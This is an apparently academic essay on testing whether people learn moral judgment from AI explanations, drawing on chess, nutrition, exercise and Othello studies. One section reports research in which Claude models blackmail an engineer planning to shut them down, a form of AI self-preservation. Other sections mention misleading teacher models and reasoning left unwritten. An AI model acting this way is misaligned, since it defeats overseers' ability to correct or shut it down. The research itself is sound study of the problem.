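### Separating reasons from verdicts

Comparing the explanation group with a group that sees only the AI's verdicts cannot rule out every other cause of a gain. The explanation group has more to read, so its members spend longer on each case, and the extra text may make the AI seem more authoritative. They might improve for those reasons even if the explanations were worthless.

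A study can test whether the content of the AI's reasons matters by giving one group fluent but empty reasons. After reading about Tom, who cancelled on his friend to go to a concert, this group might see: "Having weighed the interests of everyone involved with care and fairness, one must conclude that Tom's decision fell short of what a thoughtful friend would do." The text is as long and as confident as a real explanation, but it only repeats the verdict. If this group improves as much as the group given real explanations, their content probably made little difference. Whoever writes the empty texts has to avoid including a real reason, and even the word "friend" might remind a pupil that somebody was counting on Tom.

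Another group can receive explanations without verdicts. Its members read the AI's reasons about Tom but decide for themselves whether he acted wrongly. They have no verdicts to copy, so an improvement would be good evidence that the reasons helped.

Giving reasons without giving away the conclusion is difficult. Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) faced this problem in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, where one language model explained problems to another. For two of their three sets of questions, the explanations consisted of relevant facts, and they checked samples by hand to make sure the facts did not include the answer. In the mathematics problems the reasoning led straight to the answer, so the teacher gave only the first step. A moral explanation could likewise stop before the final weighing, and could include the points in Tom's favour. Experimenters could then show the explanations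 to other readers, without the cases, and ask them to guess the verdicts. If these readers nearly always guess correctly, the explanations are revealing the verdicts to the group that is meant to learn without them.

Comparing these groups also helps to explain a failure. If pupils who receive only reasons do better on cases the AI gets wrong than pupils who receive both reasons and verdicts, the reasons may be sound, but seeing the verdicts may lead pupils to stop thinking. An AI tutor could then withhold its verdict until the pupil has given her own.

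### Asking for the AI's view and the pupil's own

On each unseen case, experimenters can ask pupils "What would the AI say?" and, separately, "What do you think?" If the AI wrongly excuses Lena for staying at the accident, a pupil can answer in four ways:

| What would the AI say? | What do you think? | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lena did nothing wrong | She acted wrongly | The pupil knows the AI's view and rejects it |
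| Lena did nothing wrong | She did nothing wrong | The pupil agrees with the AI, from conviction or deference |
| Lena acted wrongly | She acted wrongly | The pupil may understand the case, or may be copying what she takes to be the AI's view |
| Lena acted wrongly | She did nothing wrong | The pupil has made a mistake of her own |

The third row shows a weakness in counting correct answers. A pupil who always tries to copy the AI but predicts it poorly will sometimes be right by accident when the AI is wrong. Some of the explanation group's 65 per cent could have arisen this way. The first row is much better evidence of independent judgment, because the pupil expected the AI to disagree with her and still gave the right answer.

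Asking a pupil to predict the AI's verdict first may influence her own, so it would be better to collect her own verdicts in one session and her predictions in a later one. Pupils may also take "What do you think?" to mean "What have you learned from the AI?", much as schoolchildren do with their teachers. Experimenters could tell them that the AI makes mistakes and that agreeing with it earns no credit, though some might then disagree for the sake of it, which would lower their scores on cases where the AI is right.

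Delaying the test also helps, because straight after the lessons pupils can still recall the AI's phrases and match a new story to the nearest old one. Testing them again after six weeks, with new cases of similar difficulty, would show how well they judge once those memories have faded. But pupils can remember a simple rule such as "the AI is hard on people who cancel" for months, so a delay is better at identifying those who relied on recalling phrases and old stories than those who learned to predict the AI.

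### When the AI's habits and its reasons come apart

It may be getting harder to spot when an AI's stated reasons differ from what drives its verdicts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models leave more of their reasoning unwritten, readers can be less sure that only the stated reasons influenced the answer.

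A mismatch between an AI's explanations and its verdicts is useful for testing imitation. Suppose an AI always explains its verdicts about broken promises by how far somebody relied on the promise, but also tends to side with whoever tells the story, without saying so in its explanations. That habit would be unsurprising, given how much point of view mattered in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. A pupil who has learned to predict the AI will pick up both tendencies, while one who has taken in its reasons will pick up only the concern with reliance.

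Experimenters could write four versions of a story about Owen, who pulls out of photographing a wedding. Owen tells two of them and the bride tells the other two. In one of each narrator's versions, the couple had turned away another photographer because of Owen's promise, and in the other, a friend with a good camera had already agreed to step in. This gives pairs of stories that differ only in the narrator or only in the couple's situation. Different pupils would rate each version for how wrong Owen was, from 0 to 10.

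If ratings rise by 3 points when the bride is the narrator but by only 1 point when the couple had turned someone else away, the group has probably absorbed the AI's habit. If ratings barely change with the narrator but rise by 4 points when the couple had turned someone else away, the group is following the AI's stated reason, the couple's reliance. Untaught people may side with narrators too, so comparing the group with them shows what the lessons added. People taught by the AI could well pass this test even if the AI would fail it. They would then judge Owen better than the AI does, because they apply its stated reason more faithfully.

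Experimenters can look for the AI's habits by running thousands of such pairs through it, but they will miss any habit that depends on a detail they don't think to vary. If the AI also gives less weight to promises made by text message, and every test story involves a promise made in person, pupils could imitate that habit perfectly without anyone noticing.

### Planted errors

After the unaided test, experimenters can show pupils new explanations and ask them to find what is wrong with each. One explanation might be that Lena was free to stay at the accident because emergencies come before promises. This is wrong because she was of no use there. Another could have the right verdict but a bad reason, which pupils will miss if they look only at the verdict. An example is that Lena acted wrongly because a driver should never stop at an accident.

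Researchers who study explanations of AI models use a related task. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes studies in which people judge whether a model learned from faulty data, such as a column whose missing values were replaced with the column's average. Whoever prepares the data knows what the fault is, so the question has a definite answer, whereas a question about a planted moral error has one only if careful people agree that it is an error.

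Some of the explanations must be sound, because a pupil who objects to everything will catch every error. A fair score subtracts the false alarms:

detection score = share of planted errors rejected − share of sound explanations rejected

The score is the percentage of flawed explanations a pupil rejects minus the percentage of sound ones they reject. A pupil who rejects 16 of 20 explanations with planted errors and 3 of 20 sound ones scores 80 − 15 = 65 points, while a pupil who rejects all 40 scores zero. Pupils should also say what the mistake is, since they can correctly reject an explanation out of suspicion alone.

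A pupil who is good at imitating the AI could still spot planted errors by noticing that an explanation doesn't sound like it. So the planted errors should include some that the AI actually makes, in its own words. If pupils catch mistakes that are unusual for the AI but accept its typical ones, they have probably learned what the AI is like rather than what makes its reasons good.

Planting errors in the lessons would show whether pupils accept whatever the AI tells them, but it would also make the AI a worse teacher than it is, so the main test would measure the effect of an altered AI. Experimenters can avoid this by saving the errors until after the main test. Either way, they should point out the errors before the pupils go home.

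### Machine pupils as an analogy

Researchers have tried several parts of this design with language models in place of human pupils, but the results are only a loose analogy for human learning. Chen and colleagues trained machine-learning models on the information that people in a study would see. When one kind of explanation helped the models much more than another, it also helped people more. Chen and colleagues still recommend using such trials only to decide what to test on people, because the models don't capture human cognitive biases. Those biases may matter a great deal in moral teaching, since people may defer to an AI because it sounds wise or is pleasant to talk to.

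The closest machine parallel to the teaching-transfer test is an experiment by Saha and colleagues, in which a large language model taught a smaller one to answer reasoning questions. In each of five rounds, the teacher explained two more examples and the student then answered questions the teacher had not explained. The student's accuracy rose from 55 to 61.6 per cent. When the examples gave answers without explanations, it rose to 59 per cent. Answers alone thus produced more than half of the improvement, so the teaching-transfer test must include a group that sees only verdicts. When the student studied explanations it had written itself, its accuracy fell over the rounds, which shows that having an explanation was not enough to help.

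Saha and colleagues scored the student model against the correct answers, so copying the teacher's mistakes did not raise its score. But the explained examples stayed in the student's prompt, the text that a language model works from, throughout the test, much as if a human pupil could use her lesson notes during an exam.

They also tested teachers designed to mislead. When the teacher chose to explain the questions where it expected its explanations to help least, the student's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing once the teacher had explained 60 per cent of them. A teacher prompted with false explanations lowered accuracy by about 2 points compared with an honest one. In both cases the student had the teacher's explanation of the question it was answering, so the results show how a bad adviser can mislead someone who is consulting it, but not whether the damage lasts into later,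 unaided judgments. The choice of what to explain did more harm than the false explanations, which suggests that an AI that said nothing false could mislead human pupils by explaining an unrepresentative selection of cases.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared how much explanations help while they are available with how much of that help lasts after learning. Three language models answered questions about short passages and explained their answers. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted how each would answer a different question about the same passage. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. A plain template quoting the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, but when another model rewrote such evidence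 in more fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points. The more fluent wording brought no added benefit here, which slightly supports including a group given fluent but empty reasons.

Hong and Roth then trained smaller models on the answers, with or without the explanations, and tested them without showing the explanations. For step-by-step reasoning, the results tended to agree with those from GPT-5-mini. For the template explanations, the agreement was weak or negative, so explanations that helped GPT-5-mini predict the next answer did not reliably help the smaller models learn. The comparison covers only three models and two ways of scoring, too few to put much weight on any one correlation, but it suggests that experimenters shouldn't assume an explanation that helps people while they can see it will still help them afterwards.

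In another of their results, which bears more directly on imitation, reasoning written by Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by about 18. Most of what the reasoning conveyed was apparently about the passage, and a smaller part was about Llama 3. Experimenters could run a similar test on human pupils by checking whether they have also become better at predicting the considered verdicts of people and AIs that had no part in the lessons. A pupil who has improved only at predicting the AI that taught her has probably learned that AI's peculiarities.

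### Training Claude on actions and on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the machine study closest to ethics, measures behaviour. It describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where the AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 per cent of the time, averaged over three tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI always declined reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the training responses also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

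The AI made the right choice in both sets of examples, so comparing them is quite close to comparing a verdict-only group with an explanation group. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers produced the better responses by adding instructions that may have changed more than the reasoning. Still, the difference is large and favours giving reasons.

A low rate of misbehaviour on these tests was poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Training on similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. Similarly, pupils who had practised on forty stories about cancelled favours might do well on a forty-first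 but learn little about promises.

The researchers had more success with conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, although these were much less like the tests, in which the AI itself had to act. Training on these conversations reduced misbehaviour in the tests as much as the largest set of practice scenarios had, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing the conversations, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1.

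Kutasov and colleagues also worried that a model might memorise the constitution without adopting its values. Models that recalled its contents better also tended to blackmail less, which is somewhat reassuring. But even after training, a model could give different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" Anthropic considered this gap a shortcoming because it wanted the model to hold the views the model attributed to Claude. When a person learns from an AI, a similar gap between her views and the AI's may be a good sign, if she disagrees with the AI where it is wrong.

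These scores measure conduct against standards that Anthropic chose, so they can't show that a model judges better than the people who wrote the standards. They also don't establish that reasons reliably carry over to new cases. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which aims to give a model good values and conduct, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If that happens to models trained on millions of words of examples, a gain among human pupils on cases that resemble their lessons may not show understanding either.

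### A pupil who has absorbed the AI's whole outlook

People who imitate an AI's moral reasoning may still absorb it deeply. For example, an AI might argue that people have duties only to those who could complain if someone failed them. It would conclude that promises to the dead lapse, so Daniel may with a clear conscience close the shop he promised his late father he would keep open. Suppose a pupil named Nadia is persuaded. She can apply the argument to cases the AI never discussed and give the reasons in her own words. Her judgments stay the same when a change of narrator makes no moral difference, and she still remembers the argument a year later. She gives the same answer when asked what the AI would say and what she thinks, because she sincerely agrees with it.

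Nadia would pass almost every test designed to catch imitators. She will spot planted errors that conflict with the outlook but accept those that follow from it. The exceptions are cases like a carer stealing from a man with advanced dementia and no relatives. Nadia thinks the theft does not wrong him because he will never complain, but nearly all careful people would condemn it. The experimenters will discover her mistake only if they have included a case of this kind.

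Nadia does seem to understand something. A historian of astronomy may understand Ptolemy's system, in which the planets circle the earth, well enough to work out where it places Mars. Nadia has the same kind of skill, but she believes the view she reasons from, while the historian would answer differently if someone asked where Mars really is. On Hills's definition, she lacks moral understanding of the theft because her verdict is false. But she reasons well from a false premise, so she isn't missing a mental ability that a cleverer exercise could detect.

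She would have behaved the same way if the premise had been true. A person in a slave-owning society who adopted an abolitionist's whole outlook would also agree with her teacher on nearly everything. The comparison groups could show that she had not merely memorised the abolitionist's verdicts, but it would take argument about slavery to show whether the abolitionist or her neighbours were right.

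Experimenters can still find out how Nadia holds her view. They could ask her to state the best objection to it. Or they could remind her of a conviction she had before the lessons, perhaps that it is wrong to cheat a small child, and see whether she notices the conflict. If she revises the principle, she is using her own judgment on what the AI taught her. If she keeps it and accepts the consequence, she may be showing dogmatism or intellectual courage. Philosophers often challenge each other's principles in this way, and they disagree about which of the two such a response shows.

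A more informative test may be to teach other pupils with an AI that has a different outlook, then test both groups on cases where the teachers disagree. Imitators will split as their teachers do. If the groups move towards the same verdict, at least one disagrees with its own teacher, and copying can't explain that. The pupils may be responding to the cases, or falling back on opinions they shared before the lessons, which the untaught group's answers would help to reveal. If the groups stay as far apart as the AIs, each may still understand thoroughly what it was taught, and the experimenters will have to examine the outlooks directly.

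## What people learn from AI explanations when answers can be checked

Chess puzzles and nutrition quizzes have answer keys, so experimenters can teach people with an AI, take the AI away, and mark their answers to new problems without first having to agree about ethics. Such experiments can't show whether an AI judges moral questions well, but they help in interpreting studies where people learn nothing from an AI's moral explanations. If people often fail to learn from an AI that is plainly right, that result is only weak evidence that the AI judges moral questions badly.

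### New ideas for world champions

AlphaZero is a program that taught itself to play chess better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero turns each position into a long list of numbers, and when it chooses a move it compares sequences of moves that might follow. The researchers paired the sequence it preferred with a clearly worse one. They then looked for a vector v, which is another list of numbers, such that

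v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) is AlphaZero's internal list of numbers for the position t moves into the preferred sequence, and z⁻(t) is its list for the same point in the worse sequence. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Many vectors satisfy this condition, so the researchers chose the one whose entries have the smallest sum when minus signs are ignored, which leaves most entries at zero. This vector represents something more present in the play AlphaZero chose than in the play it rejected. That might be a familiar idea, such as keeping pieces active, or one that no player has named.

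The researchers used another AI to find which of these candidates were worth teaching. For each concept, they picked an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating it. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Training the weaker version on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped it much less, so the chosen examples taught it something beyond good play in general. The researchers then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games.

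The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each tried a set of puzzles alone, studied AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. One solved 0 of 12 puzzles before studying the moves and 5 of 12 afterwards. The others went from 4 to 7 of 12, from 3 to 5 of 12, and from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. The share of puzzles the group solved rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

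In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly wasteful detour weakened Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen a few moves later. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

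The grandmasters saw the moves without any explanation in words and had to work out the idea themselves. They were therefore closer to a group given only verdicts than to one given explanations, although a sequence of moves shows the purpose of the first move, which a verdict alone doesn't. The result gives some support to the idea that a judge that can't explain its verdicts might still teach by example. It also suggests that the best human players, at least, can sometimes learn a machine's concepts.

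The researchers counted a puzzle as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the score was a form of simulation accuracy. That is fair in chess, because AlphaZero's wins show its strength and its move is very probably the better one. In ethics, the same scoring would also reward pupils for adopting the AI's mistakes.

Even in chess, this is weak evidence. Schut and colleagues describe no group of players who tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves in between, so any improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the later set. They also mention that the players may have learned only to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, which would help them predict AlphaZero's choices without understanding any particular concept. The researchers controlled for this in the machine student by also training it on random positions. They could have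 run a similar control with people by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's moves from unrelated positions, though few players that strong are available to recruit. They call the study a proof of concept.

### Explanations without recommendations

Larger experiments on easier tasks allow comparisons between ways of explaining. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) showed people pairs of meals and asked which contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up three times, in different meals, first in a pre-test, then with whatever help the experiment offered, and finally in an unaided post-test. Some of the help came from a "Meal Assistant", a simulated AI that was always right, though the researchers told people it was right only most of the time.

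For people who improved, the learning score was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

learning = (post-test score − pre-test score) ÷ (1 − pre-test score)

Someone who rose from 50 to 67 per cent would score 0.17 ÷ 0.5 = 0.34. In each of three experiments, the same people received AI help on some facts and ordinary feedback on others. Sometimes the feedback told them only whether their answer was right, and sometimes it added a one-sentence explanation. The average learning scores were:

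| AI help in the experiment | People | With AI help | Told only right or wrong | Told right or wrong, with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation before answering | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only, before answering | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers while they had it. But when the AI recommended a meal as well as explaining, people learned no more than from hearing "Correct" or "Not quite". When it gave only the explanation, they learned about as much as from the best ordinary feedback, and a repeat of that experiment with new people gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina suspect that people can act on a recommendation without thinking much about the explanation, but when they have only the explanation, they must work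 out which answer it supports.

The comparison is slightly less reliable than it looks because no single experiment included both the AI explanation alone and the explanation with a recommendation. On-screen arrows also pointed to the explanation in one design and to the recommended answer in the others, which may have affected what people read.

An AI tutor may not avoid the problem by withholding its verdict until the pupil has given her own. In the middle row of the table, people answered before they saw the Meal Assistant's opinion and explanation, but they learned no more than from being told only whether they were right. People who got feedback with an explanation also answered first, and they learned a lot. The explanations were worded the same way, but the feedback told people definitely whether they were right, while the Meal Assistant offered only its opinion. An AI moral teacher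 can't offer that certainty, except perhaps about settled cases.

Giving the explanation without the answer is much easier to copy in moral cases. An AI could point out that nobody else was there to help the injured cyclist and that Amina's colleague lost only a lunch, then leave the pupil to decide whether Amina acted wrongly. But in the nutrition quiz, the step from reason to answer was small. If only one meal contains avocado, the fact about avocados nearly settles which has more fat, while no single fact comes close to settling Daniel's case.

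In the same experiment, people who enjoy difficult thinking learned more from the explanation alone, scoring 0.39 on average against 0.26 for the rest. Moral lessons that leave pupils to draw their own conclusions may therefore be least helpful to pupils who would rather be told what to conclude. The quiz took about six minutes, so it did not measure what people remembered the next day.

### Explaining why the obvious answer is wrong

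People can learn from an AI's recommendations if its explanations address the mistake they were about to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for invented characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. A model trained on choices collected earlier from ordinary people predicted that many would pick resistance training for her, but the AI recommended pilates.

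A *unilateral* explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. A *contrastive* explanation covered only the points on which the two choices differed: resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for Natalie's flexibility.

After excluding people who appeared not to be paying attention, the researchers had 628 participants. Everyone judged five characters alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. These were the scores on the last five, adjusted for how well people did at the start:

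| Help with the 14 practice cases | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation with a unilateral explanation | 39% |
| Recommendation contrasted with a random alternative | 41% |
| Own answer first, then recommendation contrasted with it | 43% |
| Recommendation contrasted with the likely human choice | 47% |

People learned significantly more from explanations that contrasted the AI's recommendation with the likely human choice than from unilateral explanations, which covered only the recommendation. Unilateral explanations were not significantly better than no help. Contrasting the recommendation with the likely human choice also taught people more than contrasting it with a random alternative, but this difference was only marginally significant, perhaps because a random exercise often suited the character in some way and so was still worth thinking about.

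The most reliable comparison is between the groups that had AI help. The researchers excluded people in those groups who scored below 20 per cent but describe no similar rule for the group without AI, which could make the AI look more helpful than it was. No group received only the AI's recommendations, so the study can't show how much people would have learned from those alone.

This task is closer to moral judgment than the nutrition quiz was, because people had to weigh a character's goals, abilities and preferences against each other. The answer key came from a scoring formula that the researchers fitted to one kinesiologist's rankings of exercises for a series of characters. People who improved had learned to weigh the considerations more as that expert did. A sceptic could doubt that there is one best exercise for Natalie, much as people doubt that there is one right answer about Daniel.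 But the answer key at least differed from the AI's advice, which the researchers had made wrong on 4 of the 14 practice cases, so copying the AI's mistakes would not have earned marks on the final test.

People did copy the AI's mistakes during practice. When the AI was wrong, people with its help chose correctly 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those without it. People given contrastive explanations, which contrasted the AI's choice with the likely human choice, followed its wrong advice 58 per cent of the time, the same as people given unilateral explanations.

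A moral teacher could use contrast, which would suit the argument over Amina particularly well. Many people excuse her because she stopped at an accident. An AI could say that she is excused because the cyclist needed her and nobody else was there, not because of the accident itself. Pupils who hear that are less likely to excuse Lena later. Here the AI agrees with its pupils' verdict and corrects only their reason, so it would need to ask for their reasons or predict them. That fits Croce's point that a good speaker adapts an explanation to the listener.

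Contrastive explanation would work just as well for an AI that was wrong. The AI could say that many people think stealing from a man with advanced dementia wrongs him, and then argue that they are mistaken. If contrast makes an AI more influential whether or not it is right, tests of contrastive explanations need to include more cases where the AI is wrong.

The exercise study also shows that asking people whether they have learned is a poor way to find out. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they improved, and people who enjoyed the task more learned slightly less. People who answered first and then read why the AI's choice was better felt less competent than those who saw the contrast before answering, but learned about as much.

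A related idea is to explain what changes from one area to another. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, taught people how an AI's reasons for predicting heart disease differ from its reasons for predicting diabetes. For instance, chest pain is a stronger sign of heart disease, while being overweight matters for both. This helped people understand the AI's decisions about the other disease better than learning about each disease separately did. The study again measured how well people understood the AI's decisions, so it doesn't show that anyone became better at diagnosis. But an AI moral teacher could use the same method to explain why a relative's reliance on an expected inheritance might count for less than a friend's reliance on a promise.

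### Better with help, no better alone

Ordinary chatbots give recommendations freely, and several studies have found that people perform well while using them but learn little, or less than they would have without them. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which some high-school students practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot and others practised without one. The chatbot users scored lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In another experiment, management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4, but afterwards knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources.

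In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) contrast AI systems with good mentors, who track a learner's progress and care more about it than about immediate results. They also found that AI help made people less persistent. That would matter for ethics, where a person who gives up early on a case like Daniel's will probably settle for whichever consideration she noticed first.

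One study tested whether discussing news with a chatbot makes people better at spotting fake items on their own. According to the MIT Media Lab, in each of three sessions over four weeks, people judged a set of real and fake news items alone, discussed those items with a chatbot, and then judged new items without it. The chatbot improved their judgments while they were talking to it, but their unaided accuracy on new items fell over the month. MIT News reports that about a quarter of them felt they were getting better at spotting fakes even as their performance declined.

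The design is very close to a teaching-transfer test but, as Trattner notes, it had no comparison group. The later news items may have been harder, or people may have become bored, so the fall can't all be attributed to the chatbot. An untaught group judging the same items would have shown how much of the fall the chatbot caused.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) included such a group in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*. Their participants played endgames of Othello, a game in which each side tries to cover a 64-square board with discs of its own colour. One group of 111 had an AI coach for one endgame and then played two similar endgames alone. Another 100 people played all three without AI. The researchers gave the coach the best move at each turn, so its advice was reliable, and they let it share that move with anyone who asked.

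People playing with the coach finished with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those playing alone. In the two later games, the coached group's advantage was a quarter of a disc, which chance could easily produce. Coached players still rated their success in those games higher than the other group rated theirs.

### What learners did with the help

The Othello average conceals a large difference between players. Some asked where to move and did as the coach said. Others told the coach what they were thinking. Li and colleagues counted how often each person did either, and compared this with how they played:

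| What the player wrote to the coach | Correlation with score while coached | Correlation with score alone |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own thinking | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| A request for the move | +0.38 | −0.22 |

People who asked the coach for moves more often tended to play better while it was available and worse afterwards. Those who shared their thinking in at least 40 per cent of their messages finished the later games with an average of 1.8 more discs than the group that never had a coach. They were the only subgroup with a clear gain.

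One player's first message was "Where?!" and the next four were all "now?", in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. The player narrowly won the coached game with 33 discs, then averaged 24 when playing alone. Another player told the coach that White could not take a certain corner. The coach pointed out a diagonal line the player had missed, and the player replied that they hadn't realised diagonals counted. The coach could correct this mistake only because the player had revealed it. That player won the coached game and later averaged 36 discs, tying for the best unaided score in the study.

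A third player asked about general principles, such as whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones, and never asked for a move. This player lost the coached game badly, with 19 discs, and complained that the coach was not helpful. A user satisfaction survey would have counted this as a failure by the AI, but the player then averaged 36 discs without the coach.

These are correlations, and good players may simply be more likely to think aloud. The researchers used players' opening moves and self-rated skill to check whether those who thought aloud had been better at the start, and found no sign that they had. But those measures barely predicted how well people played without AI, so they could easily have missed a difference in ability or interest. An earlier study of 139 people playing Connect Four found a similar link with thinking aloud, and has the same limitation. To find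 out whether thinking aloud helps, experimenters would have to assign some people to do it.

This is easy to try in moral teaching, where the AI could ask the pupil what she thinks and why before it says anything about Tom. If she says that Tom was free to go to the concert because he never signed anything, the AI can address that misunderstanding. Hills would expect pupils who argue like this to gain more than pupils who only read the same reasons, and the Othello results are consistent with that.

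An AI's replies can also unintentionally discourage thinking. When players shared an idea, such as "I'm thinking c8, is that any good?", the coach often replied with the best move, as it did when they asked for one outright. It usually didn't give the best move when they asked why something had happened on the board. Similarly, a pupil who asks "I think Daniel should close the shop, is that right?" may get a verdict, while one who asks what would change if Daniel's father were alive may get a reason.

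### Making the learner check

Trattner's theory tries to explain why people learn so little from some kinds of help. It concerns people who judge whether evidence supports a claim. Suppose the claim is that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who do not exercise regularly, and the only evidence is a trial with trained athletes. The right response is to withhold judgment, because the trial studied the wrong people. Someone who trusts an AI can copy that answer without looking at the evidence, and Trattner calls such a task *copyable*.

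A *check-requiring* task can't be answered from the AI's verdict alone. In Trattner's example, people have to identify which of several changes to the trial would alter the right response. Testing adults who do not exercise regularly would alter it, but running the trial for ten weeks instead of eight would not. A person needs to apply the relevant rule to see the difference.

According to the theory, people mostly learn from the checks they make themselves, and they make fewer of them when they trust the AI. It describes their trust with the formula

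perceived reliability = (κ × r + m) ÷ (κ + n)

where r is how reliable people have heard the AI is, n is the number of verdicts they have seen, and m is how many of those proved right. The number κ says how many verdicts' worth of weight they give to what they have heard. Suppose people hear that two AIs are each right 80 per cent of the time, and κ is 10. After 30 cases, one AI has been right every time and the other 21 times. People will put the reliability of the better AI at (8 + 30) ÷ 40 = 95 per cent and that of the worse AI at (8 + 21) ÷ 40 = 72.5 per cent. They will then check the worse AI's answers more often, and may learn more from practising with it.

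Trattner calls this the *accuracy paradox*. If it is real, it is a serious problem for the teaching-transfer test, because a better judge could produce a smaller transfer gain by earning its pupils' trust. The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to design the task so that everyone has to check the AI's answers. Trust should then make no difference, and the less reliable AI should lose its advantage.

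So far, only simulations support the theory, and they show what follows from its assumptions, not whether people behave that way. The theory also assumes that after every case, people get a correct explanation from an independent source and so learn whether the AI was right. In ethics, people mostly lack this feedback. They would have to judge an AI's reliability by how often it agrees with them or how wise it sounds, so they might check its reasons carefully only when they already disliked its verdict.

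Questions that require checking are still easy to write for moral lessons. After the AI says that Tom was wrong to cancel, pupils could choose which of these changes would make cancelling acceptable: his friend had released him from the promise, the ticket was for a football match, or he cancelled by phone instead of by text. Knowing the AI's verdict on the original story won't help them choose. This exercise uses minimal pairs, as the test does, so experimenters would need to use different pairs in each.

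### From practice to lasting skill

The controlled experiments on nutrition, exercise and Othello all tested people in the same session as the lesson. The new problems also closely resembled the old ones: another meal with the same ingredient, another character choosing from the same seven exercises, another endgame with similar traps. Trattner points to older research showing that people seldom notice unprompted that a new case calls for a rule they already know. A pupil who can say exactly why reliance mattered in Tom's case may still not think of it when she hears about a cancelled babysitting job.

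Some teaching without AI has had lasting benefits. Rules for judging claims about medical treatments, taught in school lessons or a podcast, still helped people a year later. Corrections and media-literacy training also help people respond to false claims, but the benefit faded within weeks or months in the studies that measured how long it lasted. Trattner cites these studies for a narrower purpose, and lessons spread over a school term differ from a six-minute quiz in many ways besides their content. Still, the studies suggest that a moral course should teach a few widely useful questions, return to them on different days, and test pupils months later.

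An AI could combine the most promising methods in a lesson on Amina. It would ask the pupil what she thinks and why, then give the considerations on each side without a verdict. If the pupil says that accidents excuse broken promises, the AI would contrast that rule with the cyclist's need for help. The pupil would then say which changes to the story would alter her judgment. Experimenters could compare this with a lesson in which the AI states the same reasons and then its verdict. If only the interactive lesson produced a gain, the other lesson's failure would reflect the teaching method rather than the AI's moral judgment.

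Answers in the nutrition quiz could be marked right or wrong, but answers in ethics mostly can't. The lesson could instead use settled cases for practice and keep disputed ones for discussion. Pupils would then get firm feedback on cases where nearly everyone agrees, but they would still have only the AI's reasons to go on in the disputed cases, where a better judge would have most to teach them.

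## Whether human moral teaching carries over to new cases

People have long taught each other right and wrong without agreeing on all the answers, so their results are a fair benchmark for an AI moral teacher. If good human teachers seldom improve how people judge new cases, an AI that also fails to do so may still judge moral cases well itself.

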